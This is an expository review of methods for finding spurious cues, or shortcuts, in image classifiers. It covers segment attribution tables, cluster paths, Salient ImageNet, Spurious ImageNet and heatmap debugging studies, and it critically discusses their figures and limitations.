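### Scoring named parts of the picture

SpRAy split the tagged horse photographs into two groups because it compares heatmaps by position, and the tag falls in different places in upright and wide photographs. If a mark's position varied more, the photographs could split into many groups, each too small to notice. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) makes this criticism and proposes Segment Attribution Tables, which sort heatmap scores by content. A segmentation program outlines named parts of each photograph,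 such as the mane or a watermark. Each table gives the average score per pixel for each part, and the researchers then average the tables over many photographs.

The test used ImageNet pictures of horses and zebras, with a watermark in a random corner of the zebra pictures. In the combined table, the watermark scored 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves. The watermark's changing position didn't matter, because it counts as the same feature in any corner.

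Rare cues can also remain visible after averaging. Hinns and Martens average a part's score both over only the photographs that contain it and over all photographs, counting zero where it is missing. If a watermark appeared in 1 photograph in 100 and scored 0.0135 there, its average would be 0.0135 on the first measure and 0.000135 on the second. An auditor looking for rare shortcuts should use the first, along with the number of photographs that contain the part.

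The scores are averages per pixel, so they favour small parts. If the watermark covered 500 pixels and the mane 5,000, their total scores would be 6.75 and 25.5, which reverses the order. The watermark's higher average therefore doesn't prove that the classifier relies more on it than on the mane. Adding each part's total score and size to the tables helps to avoid this mistake.

Hinns and Martens also compared two networks on photographs of actions such as climbing, diving and fishing. One network was trained only on photographs of each action in its typical setting, such as a rock wall for climbing, while the other's training set also included some photographs in other settings. For all three actions, the person scored higher in the second network than in the first, and rock, water and sea generally scored lower. The person was the highest-scoring part in only one of the six combinations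 of network and action, so the second network probably still relied heavily on the setting.

The method depends on someone naming the right parts. In an analysis of chihuahuas, fire engines and zebras, the researchers asked ChatGPT for twelve characteristic parts of each class and edited the lists by hand. Such a list might well include a zebra's stripes but leave out a copyright tag. The segmentation program can also choose the parts itself, but a tag it fails to outline gets no row in the table.

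### Grouping activations instead of heatmaps

*Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) sorts the network's internal activations for all images into a few clusters at each of several layers, without using positions or names. An image's path is the list of clusters it falls into from layer to layer. If two images follow the same path, the network has presumably processed them similarly.

Their test used cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. With 90% probability, a cat got a red patch and a dog a blue one. A small convolutional network was right on 96.5% of ordinary test images but on only 54% after the researchers randomised the patch colours. Nearly all of 10,000 images followed one of three paths:

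| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue, 2 red |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red, 5 other |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | Mixed colours |

The 52 cats in the first row followed the same path as the dogs, and at least 50 of them had blue patches. The network had evidently grouped these images by patch colour rather than by animal.

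The researchers also report path purity, the share of images that belong to the most common class on their path, averaged over all images. It fell from 0.96 to 0.54 when they randomised the colours. This adds little, because it nearly repeats the fall in accuracy. The breakdown by colour identifies the shortcut, but it was available only because they had recorded the patches. Someone who didn't know about the patches would have to look through the images on each path and notice the colours.

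Kroeger and Bindschaedler compared the paths with gradient heatmaps, which also identified the patches. They argue that paths summarise the whole data set more clearly. That seems right for a patch this obvious, although a heatmap shows where to look. On CelebA portraits with five hair colours, a separate model given only an image's path predicted the network's answer in 90% of cases. The paths therefore preserve most of the information behind the network's answers.

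### Ranking concepts by how they change

With Segment Attribution Tables and cluster paths, an auditor must decide which parts or paths look suspicious. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, instead use the classifier's mistakes to produce a ranked list. Their method requires the correct class of each image but no labels for the shortcut.

They first cut patches from images that the classifier assigns to one class and describe the activations for these patches as sums of a few recurring patterns, called concepts. One concept might respond to birds and another to the sea. They then take images that the classifier gets wrong and change the activations by one gradient step towards the correct answer. The weights stay fixed. If a is the list of activations and the loss measures the error, the new activations are

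a′ = a − d∇ₐ(loss)

where d is the step size. They set any negative values in a′ to zero and check which concepts have appeared or disappeared.

Suppose the class is "waterbird" and the classifier relies on the sea. When it misses a waterbird on land, the bird is in the picture but the sea isn't, so the step adds the sea concept. When it mistakes a landbird at sea for a waterbird, the step removes the sea concept. The bias score is the average of two rates. The first is how often the step adds a concept to missed members of the class, minus how often it removes it. The second is how often the step removes the concept from false members, minus how often it adds it. If the rates are 70% and 80%, the score is 0.75. Concepts that belong to the class should change less consistently.

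The researchers tested this on three collections in which the shortcut agreed with the label in 95% of training images. Colored MNIST pairs digits with colours, Waterbirds pairs birds with land or water backgrounds, and CelebA pairs blond hair with gender. On Waterbirds, the patches that most strongly activated concepts with scores above 0.55 were over 80% background on average, so the researchers used 0.55 as the threshold for flagging a concept.

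They also measured how strongly the flagged concepts correlated with the known shortcut. Counting only statistically significant correlations, the averages were:

| Collection | Flagged concepts | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.389 | 0.154 |
| CelebA | 0.163 | 0.124 |

Gender is probably harder to capture than a background, because no single small patch of a portrait contains all of it. On CelebA, the flagged concepts are barely more related to gender than the others, so a person couldn't reliably infer from them that gender is the problem.

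Vitry and colleagues then suppressed the flagged concepts in the classifiers without retraining them. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 45.9% to 63.8%, and overall accuracy from 82.1% to 86.4%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by up to 10.4 points. This gain is harder to interpret because suppressing any evidence for "not blond" makes the answer "blond" more likely, which would raise accuracy on the rare images of blond men even if the evidence were sound.

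The evidence on false alarms is also incomplete. In classifiers trained on unbiased digits, no concept scored above 0.7, but the threshold for flagging a concept is 0.55, so the method could still wrongly flag concepts that score between the two values.

A more basic limitation is that the method uses only the classifier's mistakes. The planted-star network made only 10 mistakes on its test images, which would be almost nothing to analyse, and a classifier with a perfect shortcut would make none. The auditor would first have to find images in which the shortcut fails.

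## ImageNet classes recognised from their surroundings

The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, with about 1,300 training photographs in each. Diagonal maps don't work on these photographs because the objects can be anywhere in the frame, and reading heatmaps one class at a time is slow. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) reduced the work by asking people to judge a network's internal units. A unit that responds to water does so wherever the water is, so the photographs don't have to be aligned.

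### Labelling units as core or spurious

For each class, Singla and Feizi selected five of the 2,048 units in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50. The network's score for a class is a weighted sum of all 2,048 units' outputs plus a constant. Singla and Feizi averaged each unit's output over the training photographs that the network assigned to the class, multiplied the average by the unit's weight for that class, and kept the five units with the largest products.

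This ResNet-50 was adversarially trained, meaning it learned from images with small alterations designed to fool it. The units of such networks tend to correspond to things people can name. Crowd workers saw the five photographs that activated a unit most, heatmaps of the unit's response, and copies of the photographs altered to increase its output. The altered copies help when a heatmap is ambiguous. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, but the altered copy showed that the unit responded to the wires. Five workers then decided whether the pattern was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. If most of them chose a separate object or the background, the unit counted as spurious for that class.

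The first study covered 232 classes and five units in each, giving 1,160 class-unit pairs. The workers judged 160 of these pairs spurious, in 93 classes. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the work to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious pairs out of 5,000, in 357 classes. In 15 classes, all five units were spurious. These counts are probably too low. In the first study, spurious units were more common in fourth and fifth place than in the top three, so looking at more than five units per class would presumably uncover more.

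The same unit can be core for one class and spurious for another. For example, a unit that responds to mountains is core for volcanoes and valleys but spurious for marmots and skis.

The ground-truth labels here come from a majority vote among workers and can be inconsistent. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) looks at the class "groom", where four of the five units respond to nearly the same photographs. The workers judged three of these four units spurious and one core, mostly by votes of three to two.

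### Adding noise to the highlighted region

The vote establishes what a unit responds to, but another network might not use the same pattern. To test an ordinary ResNet-50, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training photographs of a class that activated a unit most and added noise where the unit responded:

x′ = x + σ(z ⊙ m)

Here x is the photograph, z is random noise, and m is the unit's heatmap, scaled from 0 to 1. The noise level σ was 0.25, low enough to leave the content recognisable. The test used noise instead of black patches because the network had never been trained on images with black regions.

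| Class | Region with noise | Drop in accuracy (points) | Net loss of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space bar | Keys | 46.2 | 30 of 65 |
| Band aid | Fingers | 41.5 | 27 of 65 |
| Plate | Food | 32.3 | 21 of 65 |
| Butterfly | Flowers | 21.5 | 14 of 65 |
| Potter's wheel | Vase | 21.5 | 14 of 65 |

The comparison is clearest for the class "drake", where the network recognised 95.4% of the unaltered images. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Water usually covers more of the picture than a head does, so it receives more noise in total. Singla and Feizi therefore repeated the test with comparable total noise and found similar trends.

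In 34 of the 93 affected classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. This count is generous because it compares the most damaging spurious region in each class with the least damaging core region.

A large drop is also hard to interpret if a person can still see the water through the noise. The network may have relied on the water and failed to recognise it under the noise, or it may have taken the noisy texture as evidence for something else. The small drops for the drake's head are evidence against a general weakness to noise, but they don't rule out a weakness to noise on smooth surfaces such as water.

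Noise on core regions reduced the accuracy of four standard networks about as much as noise on spurious regions did, averaged over classes. Singla and colleagues later identified several flaws in this comparison. It used different photographs for core and spurious regions, and the two kinds of mask could overlap. Networks that tolerate noise well would also show little difference between the regions, whichever they relied on.

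Their revised test enlarges the core mask slightly and treats everything outside it as spurious. If C is the accuracy with noise outside the core, S is the accuracy with noise on the core, and a is the average of the two, the relative core sensitivity is

(C − S) / (2 min(a, 1 − a))

The denominator is the largest gap that a network with average a could have. For example, a network with C = 95% and S = 90% has a gap of 5 points, and the largest possible gap at that average is 15 points, so its score is 0.33. A score of 0 means that noise does equal damage in both places.

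Across 42 networks, the average score was 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers, so transformers depended more on the surroundings by this measure. Networks with similar accuracy on clean photographs could also differ considerably when noise was added outside the core. For example, the accuracies of EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 were within 0.4 points of each other on clean photographs but 9.2 points apart with the noise.

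Adversarial training lowered the score of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. The search uses an adversarially trained network to find the units, so some of the cues it finds may matter less to the ordinary networks that people deploy. Each cue therefore needs a test on the network in question.

### Components that vary within a class

The five units with the largest average contribution can all respond to the same thing, and an average favours features that appear in most photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues instead look for what varies among the photographs of a class. Let c(x) be the list of contributions that the last hidden layer's units make to the class's score for image x, each one a unit's output times its weight. They subtract the class average c̄ and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions v₁, v₂, … along which the contributions vary most. The part of the score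 due to component l is

αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × vₗᵀ(c(x) − c̄)

and these parts, plus a constant, add up to the score. Neuhaus and colleagues call them neural PCA components.

A made-up hummingbird classifier with two units shows the difference. The beak unit contributes 2 to every hummingbird photograph. The feeder unit contributes 4 to the 15% of photographs with a bird feeder and 0 to the rest. The beak ranks first by average contribution, with 2 against the feeder's 0.6. But the beak's contribution has variance 0 and the feeder's has variance 2.04, so the first component is the feeder. Its α is 3.4 for photographs with a feeder and −0.6 for the others. In ImageNet, a feeder is visible in about 15% of the hummingbird photographs.

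The method misses any feature that contributes equally to every photograph of a class. The beak never appears as a component for this reason, and such a spurious cue would not appear either.

Neuhaus and colleagues also start from an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each of the 128 components with the most variance, they alter a plain grey image to maximise α. A person then reviews the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigns to the class. For each component, the reviewer also sees the five training photographs with the largest α, along with heatmaps. If a grey image turns into a feeder with no bird and the network confidently labels it "hummingbird", the feeder alone is probably enough to produce that label.

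Each class took about 45 seconds, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A second person checked the results and removed doubtful cases, leaving 322 spurious components in 233 classes. Singla and colleagues had reported 630 pairs, but they used looser criteria and missed some of the cues found here. They reported no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes that Neuhaus and colleagues chose for further tests, including hummingbird, freight car and koala.

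### A feeder without a hummingbird

The most convincing part of the study is a test on real photographs that contain the spurious feature but not the object. Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the 9 million photographs of the OpenImages collection by α and looked through the top results. They found graffiti without freight cars and eucalyptus without koalas, and they got additional pictures of hummingbird feeders from Flickr. Four networks, three of them ordinarily trained, gave these photographs the label of the missing object. Some of the feeders had bees on them, and the networks still labelled these photographs "hummingbird", even though "bee" is an ImageNet class.

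This test uses unedited photographs, so it avoids the artefacts that noise and blank patches introduce. It also needs no outline of the object. To establish the ground truth, two people only have to agree that the photograph contains no hummingbird.

The researchers built a standard benchmark, Spurious ImageNet, by collecting 75 photographs with only the spurious feature for each of 100 classes. They measured the AUC, which here is the chance that a network assigns the class a higher probability in a genuine photograph of it than in one with only the spurious feature. A network that always tells the two kinds of photograph apart should score 1. The table shows the average AUC over the 100 classes for three network designs. ImageNet-21k is a larger collection with about 21,000 classes.

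| Network | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored only 0.630. Its AUC for "flagpole" was 0.279, so it usually gave a higher "flagpole" score to an image of a flag without a pole than to an image of a flagpole.

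The averages of the stronger networks can make them look more reliable than they are. The ConvNeXt-L in the middle column had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill" because it assigned higher confidence to real quills, but it still labelled over 70% of the photographs of handwriting as "quill". It also labelled all 75 photographs of ice hockey without a visible puck as "puck".

The selection of photographs also makes networks look worse, because a photograph entered the benchmark only if at least two of four particular networks mislabelled it. The results therefore don't show how often networks mislabel feeders in general. As a check, the researchers collected ten photographs each of feeders, canal-side buildings and US flags without using any network to select them. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the building scenes "gondola" and seven of the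 flags "flagpole". Thirty photographs is a very small sample, but it shows that the selection doesn't fully explain the effect.

A more serious objection is that an ImageNet classifier has to choose one of 1,000 labels. There is no label for a bird feeder or a hockey player, so "hummingbird" or "puck" may be the best choice. The better results with ImageNet-21k, which has separate classes for feeders and flags, fit this explanation. The bees are therefore better evidence than the empty feeders, because the networks misclassified them even though the correct label was available.

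The components can also be used to repair a network without retraining. This method, SpuFix, subtracts a spurious component's α from the score whenever α is positive. In the two-unit example, it lowers the score of a feeder with no bird from 4 to 0.6. SpuFix raised the adversarially trained network's average AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ordinary test accuracy by 0.6 points. The researchers regard this loss as a good sign because, in classes such as "puck" and "balance beam", the object is often missing from the cropped test image, and a network can get those images right only by using the surroundings.

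### Needed or enough

Removing a feature tests whether the classifier needs it. Showing the feature without the object tests whether it is enough to produce the label. The two tests can give different results, as four simple rules for labelling a photograph "hummingbird" show:

| The classifier answers "hummingbird" if it detects | Bird without feeder | Feeder without bird |
|---|---|---|
| a bird | Hummingbird | Other |
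| a bird or a feeder | Hummingbird | Hummingbird |
| a bird and a feeder | Other | Hummingbird is not the answer |
| a feeder | Other | Hummingbird |

A removal test reveals no problem with the second rule, and a test with the feeder alone reveals none with the third. The Fisher vector classifier failed both tests for the copyright tag on the horse photographs.

A classifier that needs to see a feeder to recognise a hummingbird will miss hummingbirds in the wild. If a feeder alone is enough, the classifier will report hummingbirds that aren't there, and ordinary test accuracy is especially unlikely to reveal this problem if the test set contains no empty feeders.

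Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, measured both directions in models that answer questions about images. GPT-4 proposed objects that often accompany a target, and an object detector ranked photographs by whether they contained each one. The researchers then asked the models whether the target was in the picture. The models can answer "no", so this test avoids the problem of a fixed list of labels. These are the percentages of "yes" answers on the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet:

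| Model | Object and cue | Object only | Cue only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 98.4 | 91.7 | 12.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 97.0 | 83.3 | 18.8 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.2 | 90.6 | 72.9 | 9.0 | 0.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 93.0 | 77.3 | 18.4 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7 | 83.8 | 5.2 | 0.2 |

Llama-3.2's accuracy fell the most when the cue was missing, but the cue alone misled it less often than any other model except GPT-4o-mini. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell the least, but the cue alone misled it more often than Llama-3.2. A model's result on one test is therefore a poor guide to its result on the other.

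These gaps probably overstate the effect of a typical cue, because the researchers report the strongest of up to 32 proposed cues for each class. They also chose the strongest cue separately for each direction, so the cue whose absence most hurts recognition of a class may not be the one whose presence most often makes the model detect the class wrongly. The photographs with and without a cue may also differ in other ways, so a fire hydrant in a warehouse might be harder to recognise for reasons other than the missing street.

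This distinction may also explain why two studies disagree about transformers. Singla and colleagues used noise to test whether models need the surroundings, and found that transformers relied on them more than convolutional networks did. Neuhaus and colleagues tested whether the surroundings alone are enough, and found no clear difference between the two designs. Both results could be right, but transformers might also just respond differently to noise.

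### Leaving out one patch at a time

Kang and colleagues test which parts of an image a vision transformer needs without adding noise. They drop its tokens one at a time and record how far its confidence falls. Besides the ratio of averages, they compute a ratio of maxima, which is the largest fall from dropping a token outside the box around the object, divided by the largest fall from dropping one inside it. This second ratio can reveal a watermark that covers one or two patches and would hardly affect an average.

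They compared three networks of the same design, ViT-B/16. One learned from labels alone. The other two first learned from unlabelled images, by methods called DINO and MAE. MAE learns to fill in missing parts of an image, while DINO trains one network to match the output of another. On 26,317 ImageNet photographs that all three classified correctly, the average ratios were:

| Training method | Ratio of maxima | Ratio of averages |
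|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| DINO | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| MAE | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The DINO network depended much less on patches outside the box, though the design and the photographs were the same. On photographs that at least one network got wrong, the differences were smaller, with ratios of maxima of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.84. The comparison uses only one network for each method, so it doesn't show how much two DINO networks would differ.

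The ground truth is the box an annotator drew around the object, which is a rough proxy for the core feature. For the class "rapeseed", the box contains a few plants in one photograph and the whole field in another. If the network uses plants outside the smaller box, the ratio rises even though those plants are also rapeseed.

The ratio of maxima also depends on the size of the box. If a network's most influential token were equally likely to be any of the 196, it would fall outside a 40-token box 80% of the time, but outside a 160-token box only 18% of the time. Small objects therefore tend to get high ratios even without a shortcut, which makes it risky to compare classes. Box size doesn't explain DINO's advantage, which also appears when Kang and colleagues compare only objects of similar size.

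For all three networks, the classes with the highest ratios on correctly classified photographs were space bar, puck and ping-pong ball, all small objects, though their order varied. Other studies support the results for space bar and puck. All five of the "space bar" units that Singla and Feizi examined were spurious, and Neuhaus and colleagues found that hockey scenes were enough to produce the prediction "puck". *UNBOX* (2026), which describes what a classifier responds to without access to its training data or internal activations, reports that typing scenes trigger "space bar" whether or not the key is visible. *Corner Cases* (2025) reports that the strength of background cues in ImageNet is related to the object's size and position, which offers a general explanation.

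The problem with "space bar" may lie as much in the label as in the networks. Its photographs look nearly identical to those of "typewriter keyboard", another ImageNet class, so a person would have little basis for choosing between the two labels.

Kang and colleagues also compared their ratios with a version of the noise test on 4,375 photographs from 20 classes. The two methods agreed on whether the surroundings mattered more than the object in 59.5% to 79.5% of the photographs, depending on the network and the ratio. The lower figure is weak support, because two unrelated methods that each flagged 30% of photographs at random would agree on 58%. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated their scores against known shortcuts, which are rarely available on this scale.

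Dropping only the object's tokens can also test whether the surroundings are enough for a model to report the object. Hosseini and colleagues did this on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. When the cue was present and the object's tokens were removed, Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of photographs, compared with 13.5% of ordinary photographs that contained the cue but not the object. As a possible explanation, they suggest that the incomplete images are unlike the model's training data. The gap left by the missing tokens may also reveal the object, because it has the object's outline. Ordinary photographs without the object are a better test when testers can find enough of them.

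### Flagging concepts from the weights

Most of these searches need people to mark something as spurious or to outline the object. Hosseini and colleagues avoided both, but their search covers only the cues that GPT-4 proposes. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, search the network itself for shortcuts, again without human labels. They train a second model, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of a vision transformer's fully connected blocks using only a few active "concepts" at a time. The weights of this second model then give the strength of the connection from an earlier concept s to a later concept t:

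w = dₛᵀeₜ

dₛ is the total signal that concept s adds in the layers before t, and eₜ is the pattern t responds to. The result is a graph of concepts called a concept circuit.

For each class, the method starts with a late concept that strongly influences the class's score. It then measures how often each earlier concept is active together with the late one in photographs of the class from three collections. An earlier concept counts as spurious if it has a large weight but is rarely active together with the late one. In a transformer trained on ImageNet, this flagged graffiti for "freight car" and a bird feeder for "hummingbird".

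Neuhaus and colleagues had already found both cues, and their findings are the only ground truth for the search. Two known examples show that the method can find a shortcut, but not how many it misses or how often it flags something harmless.

The rule can produce both errors. A real but unusual part of an object, such as a hummingbird's spread tail, could have a large weight but appear in few photographs, and so be counted as spurious. The rule would also miss a spurious cue that nearly always accompanies the object. Chen and colleagues call concepts with large weights and frequent joint activity "causal", so if a network relied on water to recognise drakes, the water could well be labelled causal. Using three collections helps only if some of them show drakes on land.

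Large weights can also connect unrelated concepts that are rarely active together. To reduce this problem, Chen and colleagues multiply each weight by the frequency of joint activity when they build the circuit. The correction appears to work. Suppressing the ten most important concepts for a class, ranked by corrected weight, lowered the average accuracy of CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, from 60% to 22%. Suppressing the top ten by uncorrected weight lowered it only to 48%, and suppressing random concepts didn't lower it at all. But the search for shortcuts selects large weights with little joint activity, and any remaining false connections would also fit that description.

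In another experiment, on Waterbirds, Chen and colleagues suppressed the concepts that appeared in the circuit for only one of the two backgrounds, land or water. A CLIP-based classifier's accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 48% to 71%, while its accuracy on landbirds over land fell from 98% to 95%. This is better evidence that the concepts affect the classifier's predictions, but the experiment required photographs sorted by background, so someone had to know about the shortcut beforehand. The results also omit landbirds over water, the group whose accuracy would fall most if the change simply made the classifier answer "waterbird" more often.

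People also still have to look at a flagged concept's photographs to work out what it represents. They could then collect photographs that show the concept without the object, as Neuhaus and colleagues did, and check whether the network still predicts the class. This would test each flagged concept directly, including those that no earlier study had found.

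## Hospital tags and blurred backgrounds: finding a shortcut nobody has named

An accurate heatmap can still fail to expose a shortcut if the person reading it doesn't notice a problem. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, therefore tested both heatmaps and their readers. They pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. When given skies and bamboo forests with no animals in them, the network classified the skies as "bird" and the bamboo forests as "dog" 97% of the time, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds.

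The researchers then made 15 kinds of heatmap for pictures with these backgrounds and compared each with two masks. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and usually near 0 for unrelated ones. The first mask marks everything except the animal. Against it, 13 of the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. The researchers made the second mask by multiplying the first by the method's own heatmap of the same background without an animal. Against this second mask, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98.

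The higher scores mean less than they seem to, because each method's own heatmap helps determine the mask it is scored against. If a method's heatmap of an empty sky has a few bright dots, the method scores well as long as those dots stay in the same place when a bird appears. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies with noise added to the image, scored 0.98 on this mask and 0.08 on the plain one. Still, the scores on the plain mask suggest that most of the methods put a lot of weight on the background.

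For the human part of the study, 54 people played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the breeds that a model predicted, and heatmaps. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

| Heatmap | Sound model | Model that relies on backgrounds | Model trained on wrong labels |
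|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image. Most participants noticed that the background model's heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but their ratings varied widely and some still recommended the model. The researchers conclude that people failed to identify defective models from heatmaps. That seems too harsh for the first two methods, where the median rating fell by two points, but fair for Integrated Gradients, where it didn't change.

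Participants more firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, mostly because they saw it name the wrong breeds. Looking for wrong breeds won't help them detect a shortcut, since a model that uses one usually names the right breed on familiar pictures.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues studied the harder case, where the person checking the model doesn't know what the shortcut is. They used hand X-rays in five age groups, knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. To plant a shortcut, they changed one class's training images by adding a hospital tag ("MGH"), adding a pair of vertical stripes, or blurring the background. In the hand X-rays, for instance, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

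They then checked that each network had taken the shortcut. Let f(x) be the network's answer for image x, and let j be the class with the planted mark. The spurious score is

P( f(x with the mark) = j, given that x has no mark and f(x) ≠ j )

Suppose a network assigns 1,000 untagged hand X-rays to age groups other than "pre-puberty". If adding the tag changes 870 of these answers to "pre-puberty", its score is 0.87. The researchers called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the marks, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every mark and every class.

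The score is itself an insertion test, like pasting the copyright tag onto the picture of a car. It measures whether adding the mark is enough to change the network's answer, but not whether the mark is necessary for that answer. A network that answered "pre-puberty" only for small hands with a tag could score close to zero. The two cut-offs also exclude networks that depend moderately on the mark, which are probably common in practice and harder to detect.

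With networks of both kinds available, the researchers compared heatmaps in four ways, again using SSIM:

| Measure | Heatmap | Compared with | Desirable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Spurious network, marked image | A mask of the mark | High |
| Cause for concern | Spurious network, unmarked image | Normal network, unmarked image | Low |
| False alarm | Normal network, marked image | Spurious network, marked image | Low |
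| False alarm against the mask | Normal network, marked image | A mask of the mark | Low |

The cause-for-concern measure applies when an engineer has no tagged X-rays. If a spurious network's heatmaps look just like a normal network's, she can't use them to detect the problem. As a rule of thumb, the researchers treat an SSIM of 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

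The results for hand X-rays were:

| Mark and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: false alarm against the mask | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
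| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The heatmaps highlight the tag when it is in the picture, but they are nearly useless for the blur. The exact figures for blur are uncertain, since an appendix table that appears to measure the same thing under another name gives 0.49 to 0.92. The failure is still plausible, because a blurred background has no bright object or sharp outline for a heatmap to highlight.

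The false alarms are more worrying, because normal networks ignore the tag, yet their heatmaps resembled the tag's mask almost as much as those of spurious networks did. Subtracting the last tag row from the first gives the part of the similarity that reflects reliance on the tag, which is 0.09 to 0.21 for hands, 0.01 to 0.13 for knees and −0.05 to 0.07 for dogs. The negative value comes from the plain gradient, whose heatmaps matched the tag better in the normal dog networks (0.76) than in the spurious ones (0.71).

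Guided backpropagation found the tag best and also raised the most false alarms. It computes a gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU unit on the way back to the pixels. In the 2020 study, its heatmaps hardly changed when the researchers reset a trained network's upper layers to random weights. Heatmaps that depend so little on those layers mostly trace the structure of the picture, so they show a conspicuous tag whether or not the network uses it.

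The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret than the researchers suggest. They conclude that none of the methods can reveal the tag in untagged X-rays. But for every method except guided backpropagation, the values are 0.32 to 0.42 across the three tasks, which is roughly weak similarity by their rule of thumb. Taken literally, this means that the two networks' heatmaps look different even without the tag. A comparison between two normal networks with different random starting weights is missing. If their heatmaps also had a similarity of about 0.37, the engineer could learn nothing from the difference between the first two networks' heatmaps.

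The study also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag". When the researchers tested for the tag, the stripes and the blur, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. The scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, did not reveal the shortcuts. A program that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments might have helped, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested. The tables of named parts that Hinns and Martens use could miss a tag for the same reason.

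The remaining method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. For a tagged test image, it put more tagged images near the top when the network relied on the tag, which is useful to someone who already suspects the tag. Anyone else could even find the ranking reassuring, because tagged training images all belong to the same class and make the top of the list look unusually consistent.

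### A watermark that means nothing

A normal network in the 2022 study may never have seen the tag in training, so perhaps its heatmaps highlighted the tag because it was unfamiliar. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this and several other explanations in *Feature salience*. They trained convolutional networks on three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures in one version, on half of each in another, and on none in the third.

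The watermark is a shortcut only in the first version. Networks trained on that version had an AUC of 0.92 on similar pictures but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the balanced version had an AUC of 0.89 in both cases. Heatmaps that show what a network has learned should therefore highlight the watermark much more strongly for networks trained on the first version.

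All five heatmap methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance per pixel, whichever training set the network was trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this score, while whether the watermark had been a shortcut or balanced in training explained 2% to 3%. The score was highest for networks trained without watermarks, so novelty plays some part. It isn't the whole explanation, because the heatmaps also highlighted the watermark for the balanced networks, which were trained on watermarked images.

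A rough calculation shows how little 3% is. For two equally large groups whose scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is

2√(0.03/0.97) ≈ 0.35

Someone guessing from one heatmap which kind of network produced it would be right about 57% of the time. The difference was consistent, so averaging over many pictures could reveal it, but only to someone who had a similar normal network for comparison.

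Clark and colleagues got similar results with a stronger shortcut, darkening half the animal pictures and brightening half the vehicle pictures. The AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer predicted the class. For four of the five methods, the importance assigned to brightness still depended mainly on how bright the test picture was. The fifth, deconvolution, did respond to the training set.

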